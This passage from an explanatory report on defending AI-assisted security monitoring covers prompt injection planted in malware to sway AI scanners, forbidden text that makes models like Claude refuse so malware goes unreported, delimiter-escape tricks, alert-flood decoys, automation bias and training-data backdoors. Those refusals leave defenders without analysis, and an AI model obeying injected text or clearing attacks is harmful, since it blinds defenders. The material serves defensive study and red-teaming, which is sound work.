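An attacker who wants to hide an intrusion, by contrast, needs every entry that might reveal it to pass as harmless. If an intrusion leaves ten entries and each has an independent 68% chance of passing, the chance that all ten pass is only $0.68^{10}\approx0.02$. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that accepts one false claim will probably accept a similar one, so hiding an intrusion is easier than this calculation suggests. But the attacker also has less reason to repeat an attempt that failed.

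### Text found in real malware

Malware authors have started to include instructions for the language models that may analyze their code. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a malware prototype called Skynet that contained such an instruction. An anonymous user had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files. The instruction failed against both models that Check Point tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The program looked unfinished, and Check Point could only guess why its author had included the text.

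Later that year, Koi Security found similar text in a package on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular programming tool and stole passwords and access keys from people who installed it. It also contained a sentence, unused by the program, that assured the reader the code was legitimate. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of that sentence. Koi doesn't know whether the text deceived another scanner.

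The Hacker News (2025) reported that people had downloaded the package 18,988 times and that it was still available in December. Those downloads don't show that the text worked. Another project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm left the package online and the vulnerability databases didn't flag the new versions.

An attempt in June 2026 was more successful. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, examined a package from the Shai-Hulud family of npm malware. The attacker had placed text on a forbidden subject at the top of the malicious file, where it would probably trigger an AI company's safety filter. The attacker only needed the model to stop before reporting the malware, not to call the file harmless.

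Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude refused to analyse it in every setup he tried, and Gemini refused when he used its programming interface. Gemini's chatbot, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen all reported the malware. In some of the refusals, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code before the safety filter replaced its answer.

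This helps the attacker if the scanner treats a refusal as "nothing found" and lets the malware through. McAfee's antivirus program similarly left the file alone when the second DNS record it needed failed to arrive. When a model refuses, Cohen recommends sending the file to another type of analysis or to a person. Conventional checks could have caught this package anyway, because it ran code during installation, which a package supposed to contain only type definitions doesn't need to do.

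*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) mentions two more pieces of malware containing text aimed at AI analysts, macOS.Gaslight and Hades, but doesn't say whether the text worked. None of these reports identifies an organisation that was breached because its scanner trusted or followed injected text.

### Separating evidence from instructions

The most direct defence is to clearly mark which text is evidence. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, two models analysed 20 programs that contained text recommending an unsafe action. They proposed the action in 35 of 40 cases, which fell to 15 when the software presented the text only as data. Marking the evidence also helped GPT-4o mini and the network agents, but it did not fully protect any of these models.

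One weakness of these marks is that they are text, so an attacker can put the tag that ends a field inside the field itself. Tenable's researchers used a similar method to get their text out of the browser field. The software can prevent this by escaping the field's contents, which means substituting a harmless code for any character that could end the field. It can also choose a new random tag for each request, which an attacker who wrote the text earlier can't know. But a model may still be misled by text that only resembles the end of a field.

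Escaping also doesn't protect against false statements, because the model has to use the evidence to reach a verdict. Choi and colleagues told Gemini that everything in a file might come from the attacker and that it should verify any claim the file made about itself. In a direct comparison, this reduced the number of malicious programs Gemini labelled harmless from 29 to 15 out of 35.

Other defences inspect the text before the model reads it. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) explains that defences often sit outside the model because it is hard for a model to follow instructions and detect unauthorised ones at the same time. Santos-Grueiro reports that researchers tested a neural network and a filter for known patterns on 20 generated programs, and found ways around both. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also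 reports that attackers can bypass defences against prompt injection by adapting to them.

Software can also remove attacker-written text. Pasquini and colleagues built a defence that removes user-written content from the logs, and they report that it blocked their attacks without making the agents less effective. They argue that this content matters little for repairing ordinary faults, but in security the attacker's text is often the evidence. An analyst that never saw the names in DNS queries, for example, would have trouble recognising stolen data hidden in them.

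A team might also treat injected text as a sign of an attack, as Koi's scanner did. This works well for a file, where the text usually comes from whoever wrote the malware. It is riskier for network traffic, because the text doesn't show who sent it. An attacker could forge a DNS answer from the resolver's address containing an obvious injection attempt. If the system blocked the apparent sender, the office would lose its resolver again.

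### Checking where a statement came from

A model can judge a claim better if the software tells it where the claim came from and whether anything supports it. In a proposal they did not test, Choi and colleagues suggest that the software check a program's digital signature itself, then label each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted before giving it to the model. If a file names a well-known company as its maker but has no valid signature from that company, the model would no longer have to decide whether the name sounds convincing.

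The software also has to recognise when several records repeat the same claim. Suppose an attacker looks up a DNS name containing a false statement. The statement then appears in the DNS server's log, in an alert that quotes the log and in a support ticket that quotes the alert. A model may count these as three pieces of evidence, although they all come from one query.

Santos-Grueiro tested this problem with 40 false and 40 true claims about what a program could do. A rule that counted every record separately accepted 23 of the false claims. When the software grouped records that came from the same place in the program, the rule accepted none of the false claims and still accepted all the true ones. In a second test, three real analysis tools examined 16 programs, and language models combined the results into 32 drafts. Separate counting accepted the false claim in every draft, while grouping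 accepted no false claims and all 32 true ones.

The researcher built these programs and knew where each record came from. Grouping works only if the software keeps that information, and a real ticket may not show that someone copied a sentence from a log. Even records with different origins may have the same author.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the specific fields that support any harmless verdict. They didn't test this either, but the 23 accepted false claims suggest that a citation is not enough if the cited field comes from the attacker. For example, if a log entry contains the claim that a burst of DNS answers was part of an approved test, the model should have to cite the approval in a system that outsiders can't write to. Otherwise the software would reject the harmless verdict. But much harmless activity leaves no such record, such as an employee mistyping a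 password five times, so more of these cases would go to a person.

Citations can't reveal that a summary has left out an attack, because there is no statement to check. A program could number every event that the detector labelled hostile and reject any summary that doesn't mention all the numbers. This would catch missing events, but not misleading descriptions of the events included.

### Limiting what the model can do

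An organisation can also limit the damage by withholding powerful tools. When Shayoni and colleagues completely blocked the tool for changing settings, unsafe actions fell to 5%, and those that remained used other tools. But the block also prevented the models from making any of the 30 changes that someone had properly approved.

A separate program did better by checking an approval record before every change. The record had to match the device, the change and the permitted time, and text in a ticket could not alter the record. The program stopped every unsafe action and allowed all 30 approved changes. Stopping every unsafe action is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers designed the attacks without valid approvals and assumed that no attacker could forge one. The more useful result is that the check didn't block legitimate work. Santos-Grueiro found the same with a similar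 check, which refused all 15 unsafe proposals that remained after the text was presented as data and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst in charge.

This protection is strongest for actions that need approval anyway. It is harder to apply to an analyst that must block attackers within seconds, since nobody can approve each address in advance. The office could still have a program outside the model refuse any request to block the office's DNS resolver, whatever reasons the model gave. That rule would stop the analyst from blocking the resolver, but the analyst could write a false summary blaming it, and a person who trusted the summary might block the resolver by hand.

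## Overloading and misleading the people who review alerts

An attack can succeed even when the detector raises an alert, if nobody reads the alert or the person who reads it decides that nothing is wrong. Reviewers have limited time, and they usually know only what the software shows them about an event. The attacker may have written some of that information.

### The arithmetic of the alert queue

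Suppose a detector scores 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are hostile. It catches 95% of the hostile events and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It therefore raises 95 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, and the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95+1{,}000}\approx 8.7\%.$$

The share of alerts that come from hostile events is low because harmless events outnumber hostile ones by about 10,000 to one. Catching every hostile event would raise that share only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%.

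An analyst who spends five minutes on each alert can read 96 in an eight-hour shift. A team of eight can read 768, or 70% of the 1,095 alerts. If they choose at random, they read about 67 of the 95 real ones. If an attacker adds 2,000 decoys, which are alerts triggered on purpose to waste the team's time, the team can read only 25% of the 3,095 alerts, including about 24 real ones.

*SAC-AP* (2022), which models alert ranking as a game, counts an attack as successful if the defender investigates none of the alerts it raised. For an intrusion that raises three alerts, the chance that a defender who picks alerts at random misses all three rises from about 3% to 42% when the attacker adds the decoy alerts.

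Attackers can create decoys with little traffic. In the office example, 150 forged DNS answers, or about 15 kilobytes, set off one alarm. At that rate, 2,000 alarms would take about 30 megabytes, though the attacker would have to vary the forged addresses to stop the software from merging the alerts. A correct alert can also be a decoy. If an attacker guesses passwords with no hope of success, the alert is accurate but still takes five minutes to read.

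In March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, a program that automated what *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) calls the alert flood attack. The paper proposes limiting the flow of alerts with a "token bucket", a store to which the software adds tokens at a fixed rate. The software uses one token for each alert it sends, so a flood soon empties the store and the software holds back further alerts. Because these could include a real alert, the method includes a second program that looks for alerts belonging to the same attack.

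*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models floods of alerts that exhaust the reviewer's attention instead of the software. Its remedy is to highlight selected alerts at intervals so that the others don't keep interrupting the reviewer. In the paper's numerical results, deliberately ignoring some alerts produced the lowest risk. These results come from a model and don't show how a real team would perform during a flood. *RADAMS* (2021) cites tests in which feints worked against the detection program Snort, but those tests don't measure the effect on people either.

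### Ranking, and attackers who know about it

Most teams prioritize alerts rather than reading them at random. Suppose the software ranks them by score, and every real alert scores higher than 900 of the 1,000 false ones. All 95 real alerts then fall within the first 195 places, and the team reads all the real ones. Adding 2,000 decoys with low scores doesn't change this.

If the decoys score as high as real attacks, however, there are 2,195 alerts for the 768 places, and the team reads only about 35% of the real ones. An attacker can also try to lower the real attack's score, perhaps by making it resemble something the team dismisses every day. Strict ranking then does worse than random reading, because an alert in place 769 has no chance of being read, while random reading would have given it a 25% chance even during the flood.

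*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) argues that intelligent adversaries change their behaviour in response to an inspection policy. Defenders can counter this by making the policy partly random. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) assumes an attacker who knows the defender's policy and past choices but can't predict which alerts the defender will inspect this time.

In the example, the team could read the top 668 alerts and pick another 100 at random from the remaining 2,427. A low-ranked alert would then have a 4% chance of being read. That is poor protection against an attack that ends in an hour, but if an intruder raises one such alert a day for 20 days, there is a 57% chance that somebody reads at least one.

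### What fills the queue in practice

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. The 99% figure is one analyst's estimate, and survey answers varied widely. One respondent said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

Many of the alerts that people called false positives were what the researchers call benign triggers. The rule worked as intended, but the activity it matched had a legitimate reason. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that deletes data. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the analysts couldn't turn the rule off because it might catch a real one. An attacker who knew this could probably hide a real attack among the alarms set off by furniture sales.

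Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the problem with data from a supercomputing centre in Illinois. Its network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts over 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. Later in that period, it raised about 25,000 a day. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of these, leaving almost 13,800 for a team of nine. At five minutes per alert, each member would have needed 127 hours a day to read their share.

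The researchers traced 49% of the later alerts to benign triggers, 27% to failed attacks and 0.01% to successful attacks. They couldn't explain the remaining 24%. The share of "real" alerts is therefore either 0.01% or at least 27%, depending on whether failed attacks count. The centre runs an unusually open research network, so a company's figures could be quite different.

A successful attack can raise many alerts. In November 2021 an intruder got into one of the centre's database servers and used it to scan other machines, and the scanning raised 1,101 alerts. The first came at 3:44 in the morning, but an analyst didn't recognise the attack until 7:11. Yang and colleagues linked only 1,114 alerts to successful attacks in the whole later period, so nearly all of those alerts seem to come from this one night. Four of the 11 successful attacks they compared with the alert data could not be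 detected from network alerts.

The centre's software also merged alerts to reduce their number, which removed information that investigators needed. For example, when one attacker scanned 200 machines, the software might store a single alert without listing the machines. Only 52% of the later alerts identified a victim. The researchers recovered many of the missing addresses from connection logs, but the centre keeps those logs for only two years.

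Too many alerts can lead to alert fatigue, in which reviewers become less attentive and less willing to believe an alarm. The best-known possible example is the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target. A new detection system found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also turned off automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that nobody acted possibly because staff distrusted the alarms, but this is an interpretation of one case. They also cite earlier interviews by Kokulu and colleagues in which participants did not consider false positives a major problem.

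Analysts can also classify an alert correctly without being able to explain why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six real cases from the analysts' own SOC and 30 minutes to judge them without AI. The analysts classified the cases correctly 60 times out of 72 but gave a correct explanation only 22 times. In one case involving developers' traffic, 11 analysts recognised the false alarm but only one could explain it.

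Many analysts said they lacked information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the list of the organisation's machines, and they had trouble finding it in time. The score of 60 is slightly uncertain because the researchers count one case as a false alarm in their results but describe it as a true alarm in a footnote. Still, if analysts often judge by what feels normal, an attack that looks familiar has a good chance of getting past them.

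### When the software gives the wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. People may follow wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

SOC staff worry about relying too much on AI. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations who had used large language models. The researchers presented them with five risks, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. A few practitioners admitted they didn't always check a model's output. One manager said people skip the review once because the tool usually works, and then keep doing so until it becomes a habit. Most practitioners wanted models to err towards false positives, which would reduce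 missed attacks but lengthen the alert queue.

Interviews can't show how often people follow wrong advice. The most direct evidence comes from Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, a Microsoft study of its own product. In the study, 167 professional security analysts sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. A second group saw the AI's verdict on each email and could read its explanation. A third group received the emails in an order chosen by the AI but didn't know about the AI.

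The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two in each analyst's queue by giving one malicious email a "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email a "malicious" verdict. He paired the false "not malicious" verdict with an explanation suited to a genuine email on the same subject. The analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 95% of the AI's "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

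| What the AI said about the email | What the table counts | Without AI | With AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | analysts who said malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, correctly | analysts who said harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Malicious, wrongly | analysts who said malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, wrongly | analysts who said harmless | 17% | 46% |

When the AI wrongly called the malicious email safe, analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. Wrongly flagging legitimate emails made no statistically significant difference to analysts' judgments, but analysts without AI already misjudged those emails about half the time. Asking a person to confirm the AI's verdict that an email was malicious would therefore have prevented only about half of these false positives.

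The AI also helped a great deal when it was right. Analysts mistook harmless emails for malicious ones less often, and Bono estimates that they could find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they read only those the AI flagged. At the lower accuracy and higher share of malicious mail used in the experiment, the gain was 3.1 times. Most of that gain came from skipping the emails that the AI had cleared.

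Bono concludes that analysts should skip those emails because they mostly agree with the AI. This may be reasonable for ordinary mail, but if an attacker has learned how to get a message cleared, skipping it removes the only person who might notice. Analysts who saw the AI's wrong verdict still caught 54% of these emails, and those working without the AI caught 83%.

Other experiments found lower rates of automation bias, but they measured it differently:

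- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong advice overturned a medical expert's correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments of pathology images, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger.
- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

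Studies that use easy tasks probably understate the danger in security, since an attacker will look for cases that are hard to judge. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. After three tasks, the researchers secretly replaced the chatbot with a model trained to give bad advice. Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it.

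Participants were most suspicious when the chatbot told them to leave the laptop unencrypted or to disable its screen lock, because this contradicted what they knew. They generally accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the chatbot's false reason for it matched what they already believed. The rate was probably higher because participants weren't SOC analysts, couldn't search the internet, and had been instructed to use the chatbot's advice.

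Explanations don't reliably stop analysts from over-relying on the AI. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, "The sender's domain belongs to the company" is useful if the analyst can look up the domain in a few seconds, whereas "The message is consistent with normal business communication" gives them nothing to check. Thurner and colleagues also report a practitioner's warning that models can give plausible reasons for wrong answers.

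### What a person in the loop can add

Requiring a person to approve every decision gives little protection if that person sees only the software's conclusion and has a few seconds to accept it. Bono's results suggest that reviewers should reach their own judgement first. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. However, they also lose good advice, and *ContextBuddy* (2025) notes that delaying the recommendation may lead experienced analysts to rely on the AI too little. That study instead presents evidence for and against each possible type of attack, without recommending an answer.

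AI can also help with the work that Moosmann's analysts struggled to finish. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant in a working SOC that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts reports, while analysts make the decision. The assistant's designers chose these tasks after watching analysts repeatedly collect the same kinds of information by hand. But the assistant still determines what the analyst sees first, so the analyst needs a quick way to open the original records.

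The strongest argument for AI triage is that a team reading 768 alerts a day doesn't have time to review them carefully. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that closed alerts it classified as harmless. It cut false positives from 32.7 a day to about three, but it also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detectors had caught. A version that could investigate with tools kept alerts open for more of the attacks, but let through 18.7 false positives a day.

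If the first version's rates applied to the 1,095 alerts in the example, the filter would pass on about 100 false alerts and 53 to 66 real ones. The team found about 67 real ones by reading at random, so the filter by itself would find no more attacks, but it would save most of the team's day. During the flood, if the filter also closed 90% of the decoys, the team could read all the remaining alerts and find 53 to 66 real ones instead of 24.

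On an ordinary day, the team could use the saved time to read about 600 of the alerts the model had closed. If the analysts recognised every real attack they read, this would bring the total to between 80 and 85. They would do worse if they trusted the model's verdict, so the software should mix the closed alerts with others and hide the verdict until the analyst has decided. An attacker who can write text that the model reads may get it to close more alerts about real attacks than these averages suggest.

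Reviewers need evidence from a source other than the one behind the alert. In the office example, a detector reports 190 unmatched DNS answers from the resolver's address, and a language-model analyst summarises this as an attack by the resolver. A reviewer who opens the detector's log will find the same 190 packets and may think they confirm the summary. The reviewer could instead check the organisation's list of machines and services, which would show that the office depends on this address, and call the provider to find out whether its resolver sent the packets.

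Those checks might take ten minutes, twice the time allowed for each alert in the example. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which penalises the person who makes the call. The analyst also needs the authority to leave the resolver unblocked while waiting for an answer.

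## Anticipating attacks before the system is put to use

An analyst who gets an alarm about the resolver may need ten minutes to find out that the office depends on it. People in the office knew this before the detector was installed, and someone could have recorded it in the software then.

The detector can't learn the value of each service from traffic, because its training examples carry only labels such as hostile and harmless. Suppose an hour without DNS costs the office $50 in lost work for each of its 400 machines, or $20,000 in total. If ignoring the 150 forged DNS answers would cost $100, blocking the resolver for an hour is a mistake even when the detector is certain that the packets are hostile.

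Training data can't contain an attack that nobody has tried. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper on military AI for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) warned that image classifiers recognise only the kinds of things in their training data and usually give no sign that an input is unfamiliar. Anomaly detectors are meant to flag such inputs, but a new attack can look ordinary. For example, a forged DNS answer looks like a late one. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, by Hamin and five co-authors, cites a proof that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible when they overlap with familiar ones.

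### Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written account of who might attack, what they can reach and change, and what they gain. The team starts by listing every input and everyone who can write to it. Inputs to the office's detector include packets from outside, which anyone can send with almost any source address. Outsiders can also cause queries from the office's own machines. If an employee opens an email that loads a picture from a website, the laptop looks up a name that the sender chose. Other inputs are logs, stored training data, shared threat lists, analysts' labels and the file of exceptions. Colleagues can corrupt an input by accident, as when Cloudflare's engineers failed to carry over the exception for their resolver.

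Next, the team lists every action the system can take, including closing an alert, retraining the model and sending a complaint to another network. For each action, the team asks who would gain if the system took it wrongly or failed to take it. Besides intruders, a rival vendor could have a motive to cause false positives. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a 2015 accusation, which may or may not be true, that the security company Kaspersky uploaded fake malware samples to VirusTotal so that competitors' products would flag legitimate files.

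The team then ranks the threats. One simple way is to score damage and ease from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The score for ease should reflect the easiest method that would work. Hamin and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain and found 100 attempts to deceive it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Multiplying gives a very damaging but difficult attack (5 × 1) the same total as an easy attack that does little damage (1 × 5), so the team should examine every threat with a damage score of 5, whatever its total.

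Finally, the team chooses a precaution for each threat and a sign that would show the precaution has failed. That sign should come from outside the part of the system that the attacker deceives. A detector that misses data theft raises no alarm, so the lack of an alarm is not evidence that the data is safe.

The table applies these steps to the office's system, which can block DNS traffic automatically. The scores are only illustrative.

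| Threat | Who can cause it, and what they gain | Damage × ease | Precaution | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system blocks the resolver | Anyone who can send forged answers; extortion, vandalism or a distraction | 5 × 5 = 25 | Exempt the resolver from automatic blocking | A test lookup, repeated every minute, fails |
| The system misses data leaving in DNS queries | An intruder on an office machine; stolen files | 5 × 3 = 15 | Limit how much data each machine can send in DNS names | A harmless test tunnel exceeds the limit |
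| A false log entry makes the language-model analyst blame the resolver | Anyone who can get text into a log; the same gains as from forged answers | 4 × 3 = 12 | Let the model recommend blocks but not make them | A recommendation relies only on text that outsiders can write |
| Retraining makes the detector treat hostile traffic as normal | An outsider who sends traffic for weeks; a later attack raises no alarm | 4 × 2 = 8 | Test each new model on a fixed set of attacks | The model's scores for those attacks fall |
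| The system blocks a domain that the antivirus program needs | Someone who can cause odd lookups under that domain; malware stays in place | 4 × 2 = 8 | Exempt that domain | A test lookup of that domain fails |

Each precaution changes the ranking of threats. Once the resolver is exempt, forged answers can still waste an analyst's time but can't make the system cut off DNS. The damage score might drop from 5 to 1 and the total from 25 to 5, leaving data theft as the largest threat. The exemption also creates a new input, the list of exempt addresses. The office has to decide who may change that list, and has to update the list when switching providers. The test lookup is still useful because it would show within a minute that a software update had dropped the exemption.

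### What the NIST taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS add

The table contains only threats that somebody on the team thought of, and published catalogues can help find others. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models such as detectors, it lists six relevant capabilities:

- control of some training data
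- control of the labels on that data, which an attacker may lack
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the source code
- control of the inputs that the finished model judges
- the ability to query the model and see its answers

The team can check the table against this list. Forged answers and disguised data theft require control of the model's inputs, and the retraining attack requires control of training data. No row covers control of the parameters or source code, which a supplier might have, so the team should add a row for a model that someone altered before delivery. The table also has no row for breaches of privacy, which the taxonomy includes among attackers' goals. For example, a model trained on DNS logs might reveal which sites employees visit.

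Hamin and colleagues exclude ordinary hacking and failures without an attacker, such as Cloudflare's accident. They also deliberately leave open how an organisation should decide which risks to accept.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a more practical catalogue called ATLAS. It covers attackers' tactics and techniques against AI-enabled systems, along with mitigations and case studies (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as access to a model, and a technique is a way of achieving it. In ATLAS, access includes indirect use of a model through a product that contains it, so an outsider who sends packets past the office's detector and watches for an outage arguably has access to the model.

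Some techniques in ATLAS suggest new rows. D3FEND, MITRE's related catalogue of defences, describes the ATLAS technique of triggering decoy alerts in its entry *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*. In another version, the attacker floods AI agents with minor events or actions that need a person's review. The office's third precaution creates a similar queue, because someone has to consider every block the model recommends. D3FEND's *Denial of AI Service* covers both floods of requests and inputs designed to use up computing power. An attacker might send log entries that take the language-model analyst a long time to process, so that it falls behind during a real intrusion.

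ATLAS can also help the team estimate how easy an attack is. Hamin and colleagues mention two case studies that were demonstrations rather than real attacks. In one, researchers evaded a detector for the domain names that networks of infected machines generate. In the other, researchers attacked an email filter after training their own model to imitate it. ATLAS now records how strong the evidence is for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research or academic setting. The team might give such a technique a lower ease score than one that criminals already use.

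The team also needs a catalogue of conventional attacks, because some attacks, such as forging a sender's address, don't target a model. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, now overlaps slightly with ATLAS, since its October 2026 version added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). But no general catalogue records that this office depends on one outside resolver, or what harm an hour without it would do.

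### Testing with a red team

A red team is a group of people who, with permission, attack a system to find its weaknesses, either by hand or with tools they direct. The simplest test is to replay a fixed set of old attacks. This takes little effort and allows a fair comparison between versions, but a system that does well may still fail against new attacks.

Adaptive testers study the defence and change their method each time it stops them. Hamin and colleagues say that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it. They cite Tramèr and colleagues, who designed attacks for 13 existing defences and got around all of them.

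Suppose the detector catches 198 of 200 old attacks, or 99%. Hoffman repeats a calculation by Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike about a detector this good. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx0.993.$$

An attacker would have an even chance of success within 69 attempts. On average, though, the failed attempts would raise 99 alarms before the first success. The red team should therefore record more than the detection rate:

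- how many attempts it took to succeed
- how many alarms those attempts raised, and whether anyone acted on them
- how long it took someone to notice the success
- what stopped working, and how long the repair took

The red team can test the forged DNS answers on a small copy of the office's network, including its detector and automatic response, so that no forged packet reaches the internet. The testers count the packets needed to trigger a block and time how long staff take to find the cause and lift the block. They should run the test once with full knowledge of the thresholds, to find the worst case, and once with only what an outsider could learn. The copy should use the real models, because Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst poorly predicted which attacks would work on GPT-4o mini.

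A system may be vulnerable even if the red team never breaks it. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate all 100 would fail about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100}\approx0.05$). This estimate applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. Hamin and colleagues warn that current tests may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find.

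A test shows how a system performs at one moment, and new attacks or further training can change the result. It would be reasonable to run the fixed set of attacks before every change to the model, the threshold or the exceptions, even changes that look like tidying up. Testers who adapt their attacks to the system could return once a year, and whenever the system gets permission to block something new. They should add any new attack they find to the fixed set.

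### Whether to expose a model to attackers at all

A more drastic precaution is to keep learned models away from anything that an attacker can write. In 2018, Eckersley recommended that militaries avoid machine learning that is exposed to their adversaries' input, including indirect input they could foresee, until researchers understood the attacks better and could defend against them. Yet he also recommended using machine learning for defensive cybersecurity. The two recommendations seem to conflict, because a network detector gets much of its input from adversaries.

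Defensive cybersecurity includes more than detectors, which may partly explain the conflict. Elsewhere in the paper, Eckersley uses the term for fixing vulnerabilities in widely used software. He recommends formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, and fuzzing, which feeds a program many unexpected inputs to make it fail. A model that helps engineers find bugs in their own code receives little input from an enemy. But Eckersley doesn't limit his recommendation to such uses, so the conflict remains.

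His argument about damage offers a better way to reconcile them. He wanted militaries to avoid uses where unintended consequences could be catastrophic, and he noted that people can generally recover from cascading failures in communications systems, but perhaps not in weapons. By this standard, a detector that can disconnect a hospital is much harder to justify than one that only raises alerts, which may be acceptable even if attackers can deceive it. Banning every exposed model would be less practical because it would rule out learned spam filters and nearly all learned intrusion detectors.

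Hoffman assumes that states will adopt defences based on machine learning and considers how attackers would respond. To deceive such a defence reliably, attackers have to know a specific flaw, but they have few chances to experiment on a well-hidden system. Hoffman argues that they may therefore break in long before the planned attack, perhaps while developers are still training the model. They could steal the model or its data, or plant a flaw. In one experiment Hoffman cites, researchers tampered with 1% of the training data, and the model then classified malicious files carrying a hidden mark as harmless 97% of the time.

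Hoffman describes this future as a speculative worst case, and most organisations probably have more immediate worries. According to the report, attackers prefer the easiest route, such as stealing a password, and might buy a commercial product to study it. In the RAND test on images, inside knowledge made fairly little difference. An outsider who forges DNS answers mainly needs to know which resolver the office uses.

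Still, Hoffman's argument shows that the procedure above is incomplete, because it records who can write to each input but not who can read it. Training data, thresholds, lists of exceptions and red-team reports would all help someone plan an attack. The office could add a column for who can read them, and store them away from the machines an intruder is likely to reach first.

Hoffman also argues that defenders may have reason to break into an adversary's network to learn its methods. An ordinary company can't legally do that, so it relies on its own tests and on what others publish.

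### Attacks that nobody listed

People can't list every attack in advance. Hamin and colleagues found more than 11,354 papers on attacks against machine learning and on related defences, posted to one public archive between 2021 and July 2024. MITRE's ATLAS listed 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025, and EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives a later figure of 170. MITRE identified some of these techniques only after something had gone wrong. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes an investigation of incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can complete tasks without continuous supervision.

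Advance testing can't prevent every attack. Hamin and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. Hoffman points out that retraining a model to resist one deception may make it more vulnerable to another. Testing is still worthwhile because it can block many routes of attack and make an attack too difficult for some people to attempt. But the office also needs protection from attacks that nobody anticipated.

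One approach is to plan for failures instead of attacks. There may be thousands of ways to make the system block the resolver, but exempting the resolver from blocking prevents this whether the cause is a forged packet, poisoned training data or a method that nobody has invented yet. Hamin and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which designers assume that a language model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it. Hoffman wants organisations to assess whether a model can "fail gracefully", meaning without catastrophic harm to whatever depends on it.

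This approach is less effective against missed attacks, because a rule that forbids a block can't make the detector catch an attack. The office needs a second safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as the limit on data in DNS names. A patient thief could stay below that limit, though the theft would take longer.

AI can also search for attacks that people have missed. Hoffman quotes Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each one needs tuning to its target. Ioannou and colleagues' 2026 experiment partly contradicts this, since their program learned to evade undefended detectors by trial and error. But when the researchers added a second model to detect altered inputs, they had to choose how many points the program lost each time that model caught it. A different penalty might have produced a stronger attacker, so some of the tuning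 still depended on people.

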